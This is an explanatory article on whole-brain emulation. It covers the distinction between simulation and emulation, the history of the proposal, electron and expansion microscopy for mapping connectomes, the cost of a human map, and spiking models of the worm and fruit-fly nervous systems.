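# Whole-brain emulation: running a human brain on digital hardware and removing its biological limits

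## What whole-brain emulation is and which biological limits are at issue

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer program. A laboratory would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model of every part that matters to its function, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the copy were good enough, the program would behave essentially as the original brain does. Many writers call such a copy an upload. Nobody has yet made one of any animal, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. In May 2026, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an overview from the Allen Institute in Seattle, estimated that emulation was three to eight years away for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish and a few decades away for a human.

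Much of the interest in whole-brain emulation concerns what could happen after a brain is copied. A program needs no blood supply and doesn't have to fit inside a skull. It can run faster or slower than a brain, and people can duplicate or change it. How much any of this would improve the mind depends on how brains work and on what the copy reproduces.

### Neurons, synapses and the basic figures

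A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so the information lies mostly in their timing and in how strongly each synapse passes on their effect.

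Those strengths change with use, and new synapses form while old ones disappear. Most neuroscientists think these changes, called plasticity, underlie learning and memory. Neuromodulation acts more broadly and often more slowly. Chemicals such as dopamine change how readily whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a fed one.

The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, places 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and adds 84 billion other cells, most of them glia, which support and regulate the neurons. The 86 billion figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains with between 79 and 95 billion neurons each, a sample that only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion.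 Roberto Lent's group applied the same method to five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Lent still defends the higher figure in a 2025 reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute matters little for emulation, since it changes the size of the task by less than a factor of two.

Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health*, a review that collects several estimates, gives a total of 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen at rest, some 49 millilitres a minute by the figures in the review *Synapses*. The body gets roughly 20 joules from each millilitre of oxygen, so the brain runs on about 16 watts, which most authors round to 20.

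### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey with more than 45 expert contributors, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs but need not reproduce its internal dynamics. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would be at most a simulation of that person. It might write new entries that the diarist's friends would accept as genuine, but nothing in it corresponds to the diarist's neurons, and it would have little basis for responding as the diarist would on subjects the diary never mentions.

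The difference has a mathematical form, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its inputs. The state evolves by a rule f and produces outputs by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as the brain's rule f after a one-to-one translation of brain states into program states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest error in the starting state grows until copy and original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors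 stay below the brain's own noise level. People remain themselves despite that noise, and such a copy would follow a course that the original brain might have taken.

The distinction matters more for an altered brain than for an unaltered one. Suppose someone wants to know what would happen if the neurons in one region became slightly more excitable. Unlike the diary model, an emulation has a parameter they can change to find out, and the effects follow from the same causes as they would in tissue.

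Researchers do not always use these terms as defined here. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for a general audience, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Neuroscientists also use "simulating" for running any model of neurons on a computer, whatever its fidelity.

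How much detail is enough? Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by five requirements. The model must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome, a map of the connections at the level of single synapses
- represent the diversity of cell types
- treat each neuron at least as a point neuron, a unit that sums its inputs and fires but has no shape
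- operate at the timescale of spikes.

The current version of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) sets the threshold for "whole brain" at no less than 95% of the brain's neurons, across 95% of its volume. An earlier version required at least 90% of the neurons.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. Without a connectome, the model is a human-sized simulation, not an emulation of any person's brain.

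The five requirements omit both plasticity and neuromodulation, so a program could meet them all and be unable to form a memory. Schons argues in his essay that any viable emulation must also include wiring that changes with activity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. His longer list is the better guide here, because a mind that cannot learn gains little from extra speed or a longer life. Which features a faithful copy needs is an open empirical question, and the survey's executive summary, in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, lists glia and neuromodulators among the undecided cases.

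### How the proposal developed

In *If Uploads Come First*, an early and influential account, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence. Copying a brain would then be the easier route. Engineers would need a good enough model of each small unit, such as a cell or a synapse, and a record of how the units connect. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he understands the language it is written in. He argued that uploads could run faster than people, keep backups, and multiply by copying, and that wages would fall as a result. He also expected failures along the way, and thought that copies with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad.

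Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They listed the technologies needed to scan a brain, interpret the scan and run the model, and estimated the computing power required for several levels of detail. Their plan assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between single atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering to function. Computers have such a level, since an emulator of an old machine can reproduce its logic and ignore the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains, like turbulent fluids, had no such level.

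They also graded success, starting with a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The next grade is a model that produces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, followed by one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species. Above that, an "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. They name three further criteria but set them aside as too poorly understood: whether the copy could fill the person's social role, whether it would have experiences, and whether it would be the same person. A minimal emulation with fixed synapses could not reach even the species grade, because that grade requires learning.

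Writers then turned from how to make a copy to what a digital mind might do better than a human one. Sotala (2012) sorted the advantages in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) listed ten, from the speed of transistors to new mental modules for engineering or business strategy. The research group AI Impacts reprinted the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

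Both lists are easy to misread because they cover uploads together with artificial intelligences that engineers design from scratch. Engineers can fit a new program to the hardware, whereas an upload starts with a program copied from a brain. Bostrom observes that the first emulations could not swap memories as data files, since no two brains store them in a common format. Sotala warns that self-modification may be harder for uploads if nobody yet understands the brain.

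### Copying, running and redesigning

The term "whole-brain emulation" covers three projects that require different resources. Copying a brain faithfully requires data and good models of its parts. Running the copy under new conditions, at a higher speed or in many instances, requires hardware and electricity. Redesigning it, by adding neurons or changing how they connect, requires knowing how the change would affect the mind as a whole.

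Copying a brain successfully does not reveal how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom think it possible to know every component of a brain and every local interaction without understanding how these produce intelligence. Hanson inferred in 1994 that if people understood the brain only to a limited extent, they might surround themselves with artificial additions, but inside they would keep much the same motives and abilities.

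Trial and error could, in principle, get around this obstacle. Sotala describes an upload that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, gives each a different modification, tests them over a long period and deletes the ones that turn out harmful or useless. Bostrom also counts it as an advantage that experimenters could easily add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex and see what happens. But experiments that are easy to run can still fail often, and the procedure treats copies that may be people as disposable test material.

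### Limits of the body, the material and the design

Some of the limits that an emulation might escape come from the body: the energy it can spare, the size of the skull, and the length of a life. Others come from the brain's material, because neurons are unreliable and signal slowly compared with electronics. The rest come from the brain's design, including how it divides up its work and how few items it can hold in mind at once. These categories overlap somewhat. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, points out that neurons handle little energy for their size, which restricts how much information they can carry and how cleanly, so a shortage of energy also makes their signals noisier.

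The effect of removing a biological limit depends on the limit. A computer has no skull to restrict the brain's size, but a faithful copy of a brain has exactly as many neurons as the original, so the extra room makes no difference until somebody adds more. By contrast, if the hardware is fast enough, every signal delay in the emulated brain shrinks in proportion, and the same thoughts take less real time, although they still take the same number of steps.

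In a passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom argues that the brain's noisy, unreliable parts force it to use several elements where one reliable element would do, so a digital brain could be more efficient. This applies to a brain designed for digital hardware, but an emulation copies the redundant circuits too and gains no efficiency until someone finds and removes them. Working memory, which Bostrom puts at four or five chunks of information, is also a property of the circuits, so installing more computer memory would not enlarge it.

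Emulation seems to remove the limit on lifespan, since a program need not include the decay of ageing cells. It is less certain that the mind could use the extra time. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* uses a figure of 4.7 bits per synapse to estimate a capacity of 58 to 580 terabytes, which is several hundred thousand times as much even at the low end. The first estimate measures what people retain and the second what their synapses might hold, so together they suggest that an ordinary life leaves most of the brain's capacity unused. Hanson was more cautious and thought that uploads might lose their sanity or their ability to learn after hundreds or thousands of subjective years.

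According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), thinking may make people feel tired even when they have energy left, because they evolved to conserve it. If that is right, tiredness is part of how the brain regulates itself, and a faithful copy would still tire after a few hours of hard work, even with ample electricity. Sotala mentions two remedies. One is to replace the tired copy with a snapshot of the same mind taken when it was rested, which requires only storage and a willingness to lose the memories formed since then. The other is to edit out the neural effects of fatigue, which requires finding them and knowing what else they do.

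A copied brain therefore inherits a design that developed under limits that no longer apply to it. For energy, speed, number and design in turn, the question is which gains come with the new hardware and which must wait until someone knows how to change the brain itself.

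## Mapping the structure of a brain

The first step in copying a brain is to map its connectome. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the width of a synapse as 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), the gap between its two sides as 20 to 30, and the width of the thinnest axons as about 50. Most specialists therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, and no instrument reaches the required resolution throughout a living brain, so laboratories work on dead tissue. They preserve it, cut or expand it, and image it. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes.

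The largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map contains 166,691 neurons. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) first reported it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and *Cell* published it in September 2026. The project illustrates what each step of mapping a brain involves.

### Preserving and cutting the tissue

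To preserve a mammal's brain, technicians pump chemical fixatives through the blood vessels as the animal dies. The fixatives bind the tissue's proteins together and stop decay. Technicians then remove the brain and, for electron microscopy, treat it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. They must also cut all but the smallest brains into pieces that the chemicals can penetrate and the microscopes can hold. The team that mapped a male fly's nervous system cut it into 66 pieces, even though it is the size of a poppy seed, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, the British research funding agency. Slabs a millimetre thick work reliably, but larger brains are harder to cut smoothly. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each covers a depth of 20 nanometres, and damage to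 a few of them can prevent researchers from tracing it.

Death and fixation erase the brain's momentary state, including the voltage of each cell and the shifting levels of chemicals such as dopamine. Fixation also distorts the tissue. In 2015, Korogod, Petersen and Knott compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex they had frozen rapidly under high pressure. The fixed tissue had lost much of the space between its cells, its glia took up more room, and its synapses had fewer packets of transmitter docked and ready for release. These changes need not hide which neurons connect, but they could mislead anyone who tried to estimate a synapse's strength from its appearance.

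A human brain would also have to stay preserved for years while it was being mapped. In 2018 the non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig brain that a company had chemically fixed and then stored at about −135 °C. The judges examined electron microscope images of samples from the brain and found its fine structure well preserved. They assessed only structure, and nobody can yet check whether a preserved brain retains everything a working copy would need, because that would require making such a copy.

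### Imaging

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the maps that show individual synapses. *CAVE*, a 2025 paper on shared proofreading software, describes electron microscopy as the only technique currently able to reconstruct every synaptic connection in a block of tissue. Some laboratories cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others scan the face of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. Berg and colleagues used an ion beam to shave the tissue from their fly, producing voxels 8 nanometres on each side. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and collected 160 trillion voxels from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. At that rate, one microscope would take about 90 years to image one cubic millimetre.

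Faster machines split the electron beam into as many as 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts each machine's average speed, including downtime, at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, which is enough to image a cubic millimetre at 10-nanometre resolution in two to four months.

The images show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry. Software can often predict which transmitter a neuron releases from how its synapses look, and Berg's team used these predictions. But the images do not show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels sit in a neuron's membrane. These molecules help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires, so modellers have to estimate their effects by other means.

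Expansion microscopy captures more of the tissue's chemistry than electron microscopy does. Researchers embed thin slices of tissue in a gel that swells in water, spreading the tissue evenly until an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Standard recipes enlarge the tissue 4 to 16 times, and recent ones up to 40 times. In 2025, a method called LICONN reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Its developers traced neurons in small samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as electron microscopists do. They also attached fluorescent labels to chosen proteins in the same samples, which let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see some gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy tends to miss. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took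 6.5 hours, so a whole cubic millimetre would take about nine months at that rate. The speed reflects the fairly cheap microscope they used, and faster optics could increase it.

Labels can also identify whole neurons. In protein barcoding, viruses carry genes into the neurons of a living animal, and each neuron then makes its own random combination of marker proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are about 34 million combinations. In a human brain, about 2,400 neurons would share each combination, but this matters most when neurons with the same barcode are also connected. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that this would affect about 10 million of 80 billion neurons, which compares well with current tracing errors. Delivering the genes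 is a harder problem, since one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells from the bloodstream. Barcoding also has to begin before death, so it cannot help with a brain that is already preserved.

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so using them would greatly reduce the cutting needed, and the sample can usually still be imaged by another method afterwards. Researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples and at synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators with limited time for each research team. One consortium plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. That resolution would show cell bodies and larger fibres but is too coarse to trace the wiring.

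| Method | Finest detail shown in brain tissue | Speed of one instrument | Molecular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Under 10 nanometres across; 5 to 100 in depth, depending on the layer | 100 to 200 million voxels a second | Very little |
| Expansion microscopy | About 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth | About 17 million voxels a second | Around 20 proteins so far |
| X-ray imaging | Under 40 nanometres in specialised conditions | Too slow so far for a whole mammalian brain | Density and chemical elements, few specific molecules |

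### Tracing the neurons and correcting the errors

Before tracing, software has to align neighbouring images, because a small shift can break every thin axon that crosses the join. A neural network then groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. The fly project used flood-filling networks, which start from a point inside a neuron and extend its shape outward until they reach a membrane. Other software detected 46 million sites where neurons send signals and 312 million where they receive them. About 82% of its detections were correct, and it found about 81% of the actual sites.

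Tracing software can mistakenly break one neuron into several pieces, which loses connections, or fuse two neurons into one, which adds false ones. People correct both errors by inspecting the images, which took an estimated 44 person-years for the male fly. The proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections. By the end, 98.9% of the cell nuclei that the software had assigned to neurons belonged to a proofread cell.

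The map's connections are less complete than its neurons. Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to a proofread neuron for only 40.1% of the connections, mainly because many of the finest branches on the receiving side remain unattached. That is about 125 million of 312 million, close to the 124 million connections that UKRI reports for the map. If the losses are spread evenly, strong pathways still show up because they contain many synapses, but a copy of one individual might depend on some of the missing connections.

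Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's. Proofreading just the local branches of one axon from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER is an AI system that proposes ways to join fragments and checks whether the result looks like a real neuron. A 2025 preprint reported that it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that proofreading with such tools should cost about as much as imaging.

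Most projects have yet to benefit. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading the dominant expense in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*. They found that simple statistics of the whole network settle towards fixed values as corrections accumulate, so a laboratory can see when further work would change them little. This is a sensible stopping rule for studying how a circuit is organised, but it is less suitable for copying a person, whose memories may depend on particular synapses that barely affect these statistics.

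### What has been mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, of both sexes and at several ages.

Almost 40 years passed between the map of the worm's nervous system and that of an adult fly's brain. In October 2024 FlyWire, an online project in which scientists and trained proofreaders correct the tracing of neurons together, published a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons. The 21 million images used to make it came from Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A map of a male fly adds an intact nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow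 a signal from the sense organs to the neurons that drive the muscles. Modellers have already built working programs from fly connectomes.

With several flies mapped, researchers can also study how much individuals differ. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps, which suggests that flies share most of their basic plan. But neurons of the same type can have different synapses, and in mice the wiring also varies with experience, so a map of one person could not simply replace a map of another. Bock now wants to use electron microscopy for many smaller, comparative projects instead of a single larger brain, which could show how much of a connectome varies between individuals. The $19 million effort would open the technique to laboratories that lack the equipment.

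Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are still proofreading their reconstructions. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) combines electron and light microscopy of the same fish, so its map also marks many neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. A group at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, is mapping a fish whose brain activity it recorded first, so modellers can check what a given piece of wiring did in the living animal.

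Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest published piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders had finished about 1,700 of its neurons by the time of the 2025 survey. The largest human piece, from the temporal cortex, is also about one cubic millimetre. It has around 16,000 neurons, of which 104 had been fully proofread. A whole human brain has about 1.2 million times that volume. In February 2026, *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* still put the practical upper limit for synaptic resolution at approximately one cubic millimetre, although several groups are working towards ten cubic millimetres in the mouse.

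### What a human map would cost

The full cost of reconstructing a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, in 2025 dollars. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 the total would be $86 billion, and at one cent it would be $860 million. Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. They assume budgets of $100 billion for a human connectome and $1 billion for a mouse connectome, which allow a little over $1 per human neuron and about $14 per mouse neuron.

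A per-neuron price based on zebrafish does not apply directly to humans, because human neurons take up more space. By the same group's figures, a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's but 30 million times the volume. Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce about 14 billion voxels per neuron, which would take a 91-beam electron microscope 70 seconds at 200 million voxels a second. Advanced instruments cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, so imaging alone would cost roughly $20 to $100 per neuron. Even if AI made proofreading free, imaging would have to become at least 20 times cheaper to cost $1 per neuron, and about 2,000 times cheaper to cost one cent.

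Imaging time depends on how many of these microscopes someone is willing to buy. Twenty could image a mouse brain in about four years. A human brain would take about 190,000 machine-years, or 19,000 machines working for a decade. Only a handful of facilities worldwide own even a few comparable instruments.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes). The world's digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes, so the uncompressed images of one human brain would fill between an eighth and a sixth of it. AI-based compression can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. That would reduce the mouse images to about 8,000 terabytes and the human images to between 16 and 22 exabytes, which the largest data centres could plausibly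 hold.

Compression also makes it feasible to move the images off the microscopes. A one-year scan of a human brain would produce about 600 terabits a second uncompressed and about 5 compressed. Molecular labels increase these figures, since 30 separate colours mean 30 times the data. Compression that keeps neurons traceable may still lose details that an emulation might need. Discarding the fine structure inside cells would be risky as long as nobody knows which details matter. The size of the images doesn't determine how much memory a running model needs, because the model uses only what researchers extract from them.

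### Why dead tissue is easier to map than a living brain is to record

These obstacles are all matters of scale, so more machines, better software or more time can overcome them. Recording from a living brain is harder because the activity has to be captured as it happens. A complete recording would have to follow every neuron at once, fast enough to catch single spikes. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Stronger light damages the cells, and electrodes record only from nearby neurons. The largest mouse recordings follow about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain, at 6 to 10 images a second.

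A preserved brain does not change during imaging, so a laboratory can spend years on the images. It can also cut the brain until every part lies near a surface and stain it with substances that would kill a living animal. Because no two parts have to be imaged at the same moment, the laboratory can divide the pieces among any number of microscopes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore describes mapping a mammalian connectome as technically difficult but not fundamentally limited in the way that whole-brain recording appears to be.

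Most mapping methods destroy the tissue, so a team that later learns it should have labelled another protein cannot scan the same brain again. The map also shows the wiring at only one moment and does not directly show how synapses change with learning. For a mouse or a human, researchers will have to infer much of what the neurons do from their shapes, connections and molecules.

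## Turning a wiring map into a working model

To run a connectome as a program, modellers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes, and how both change with experience and with the chemicals around the cells. They must measure these properties in living tissue or infer them from the map.

The worm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring map can leave out. Researchers have had its wiring since 1986, but no model yet reproduces its full behaviour. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by stimulating single neurons with light and recording the others. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals they release outside the synapses. The worm's genome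 encodes over 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules of this kind, and a wiring map doesn't show the routes they take.

### The equations of a simple neuron

Most models of whole brains use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a kind of point neuron. Inputs push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this scheme to the brain of an adult fruit fly. Each neuron i follows two equations:

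dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage and g_i is its current input, which fades within milliseconds. When another neuron j fires, g_i changes by w_ji, which is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by a constant W and by +1 if j is excitatory or −1 if inhibitory.

| Term | Value in the fly model | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses from j to i | Different for each pair | The connectome |
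| Sign of j's effect | +1 or −1 | Software's guess at the transmitter, from the same images |
| Effect of one synapse, W | 0.275 millivolts | Tuned by the modellers |
| Resting voltage and threshold | −52 and −45 millivolts | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Leak time T and input decay time τ | 20 and 5 milliseconds | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Delay before a spike takes effect | 1.8 milliseconds | Earlier fly recordings |
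| Pause after firing | 2.2 milliseconds | Earlier fly models |

Only the synapse counts come directly from the wiring map. All neurons, whatever their type, share the same threshold, leak and delays. With these values, a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at most, so roughly 160 must act together to reach the threshold, which is 7 millivolts above rest. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which uses the same neuron model, gives the same figure. The weights w_ji never change, so the model cannot learn.

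### Estimating a synapse's strength from its size

Multiplying a synapse count by one constant assumes that all synapses are equally strong, which is a poor assumption for mammals. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, a study of the cat's visual cortex, cites recordings from rat cortex in which connection strength varied 20-fold and depended only weakly on the number of synapses. A model of a mammal's brain therefore needs a separate estimate of strength for each synapse, and the best clue in the images is the synapse's size.

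Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, tested whether a synapse's size indicates its strength in slices of mouse cortex. They made one neuron fire, measured the voltage response in a partner neuron, and then used light and electron microscopes to find every synapse between the two. Strength increased linearly with synapse size. Such measurements are laborious. According to a 2019 doctoral thesis by Schuhknecht, a member of the team, the group recorded from 59 connected pairs, but only 10, with 16 synapses in total, met its standards for both the recording and the anatomy. In those 10 pairs, the correlation between total synaptic area and average response was 0.73.

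This is good evidence that a synapse's size helps predict its strength, but the sample was only ten pairs, and a correlation of 0.73 leaves much of the variation unexplained. The neurons were all excitatory cells from the upper layers of one cortical area, and the ten pairs had stronger connections than the other pairs in the thesis. Inhibitory synapses and other brain regions would need their own measurements. Holler and colleagues also estimated that a synapse has at least 2.7 sites that release transmitter, whereas a common model assumes one, so a single number may not fully describe how a synapse behaves.

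Synapse size does not indicate a neuron's internal properties, such as which ion channels it has. Molecular labels could identify some of these properties. Modellers could also work out a cell's type from its shape and assign it the properties measured in other cells of that type.

Another option is to set the missing parameters by training. Lappalainen and colleagues built flyvis, a model of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, with connections taken from the connectome. They trained its 734 remaining parameters until the network could estimate motion in a moving scene, and found that the trained units behaved much like the fly's own neurons. It is hard to tell how much the wiring contributes to such a result. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of flyvis, compares it with other kinds of network but warns that these also differ from it in their time constants and training schedules.

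### How much detail a model needs

In a real neuron, unlike a point neuron, a signal weakens as it travels along a dendrite, so a synapse's effect depends on its location. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A compartment model captures this by dividing the neuron into connected parts, each with its own voltage and ion channels. More detailed models could also track the chemistry inside the cell, including the proteins that strengthen or weaken a synapse.

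Experts disagree about which level of detail is enough. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, most participants placed the necessary level between networks of simple spiking neurons and models that include the cell's metabolism. A few thought an emulation would need finer detail, at least at first.

A model that omits ion channels, dendrites and neuropeptides may fail in situations nobody has tested, because evolution has put them to use. But each added level of detail brings parameters that nobody has measured. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large brain models, argues that the many dimensions and assumptions of a highly detailed model make it harder to explore, interpret and fit to an individual subject. An emulation has to be fitted to an individual. Eve Marder's group has also shown, in a small circuit that controls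 the stomach of crabs and lobsters, that quite different combinations of cell properties can produce nearly the same rhythm. A detailed model can therefore match the recorded activity with the wrong parameters, and the error may appear only when conditions change.

Researchers can use small animals to test how much detail an emulation needs. They can model the same worm or fly at several levels of detail, then see at which level extra parameters stop improving predictions about animals they did not use to build the model. The answer may depend on the goal, since reproducing a reflex probably requires less detailed neuron models than reproducing a person's memories.

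### Models of the worm

OpenWorm, an open-science project started in 2011, set out to model *C. elegans* from its ion channels up to its behaviour. Its members had electrical recordings for only a small subset of the channels and estimated the rest from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm cannot respond to sensory input.

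BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others according to their function. It then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those recorded in real worms. Connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the network zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches disrupts the simulated worm's forward movement.

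The team tuned the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, so the match is not independent evidence that the synapse strengths are correct. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm. The model leaves out neuropeptides and more than half of the worm's neurons.

### A model of the whole fly brain

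Shiu and colleagues used much simpler neurons but included 127,400 of them, all that FlyWire's proofreaders had finished at the time. The model's neurons don't fire until a user activates some of them. In the main experiment, the team activated neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes a second, MN9 responded in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 responded in 1 run out of 100, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

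The team had set W using this same response, so its other tests are more informative. In one, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87%, because most neurons do not move the proboscis.

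More surprisingly, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team activated them in living flies, fewer of the animals extended the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also worked for a separate circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. It correctly predicted that one set of touch neurons would barely activate a neuron to which it has 78 synapses, though the connection strengths on the map would have suggested a stronger response.

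Overall, experiments agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. Without the test of 106 neuron types, the figure was 84%. Raising or lowering W by 30% reduced the overall accuracy to 88% or 85%, respectively, so the results do not depend on an exact value of W. Changing other assumptions can alter the results. For example, the model treats glutamate as always inhibitory, although it can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the team made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

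All the model's neurons rest at zero activity, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. As a result, the model missed a neuron that probably triggers feeding by silencing an inhibitory neuron. It also failed to identify the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the team blocked neuropeptide production in Usnea, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, which suggests that it works partly through signals absent from the model.

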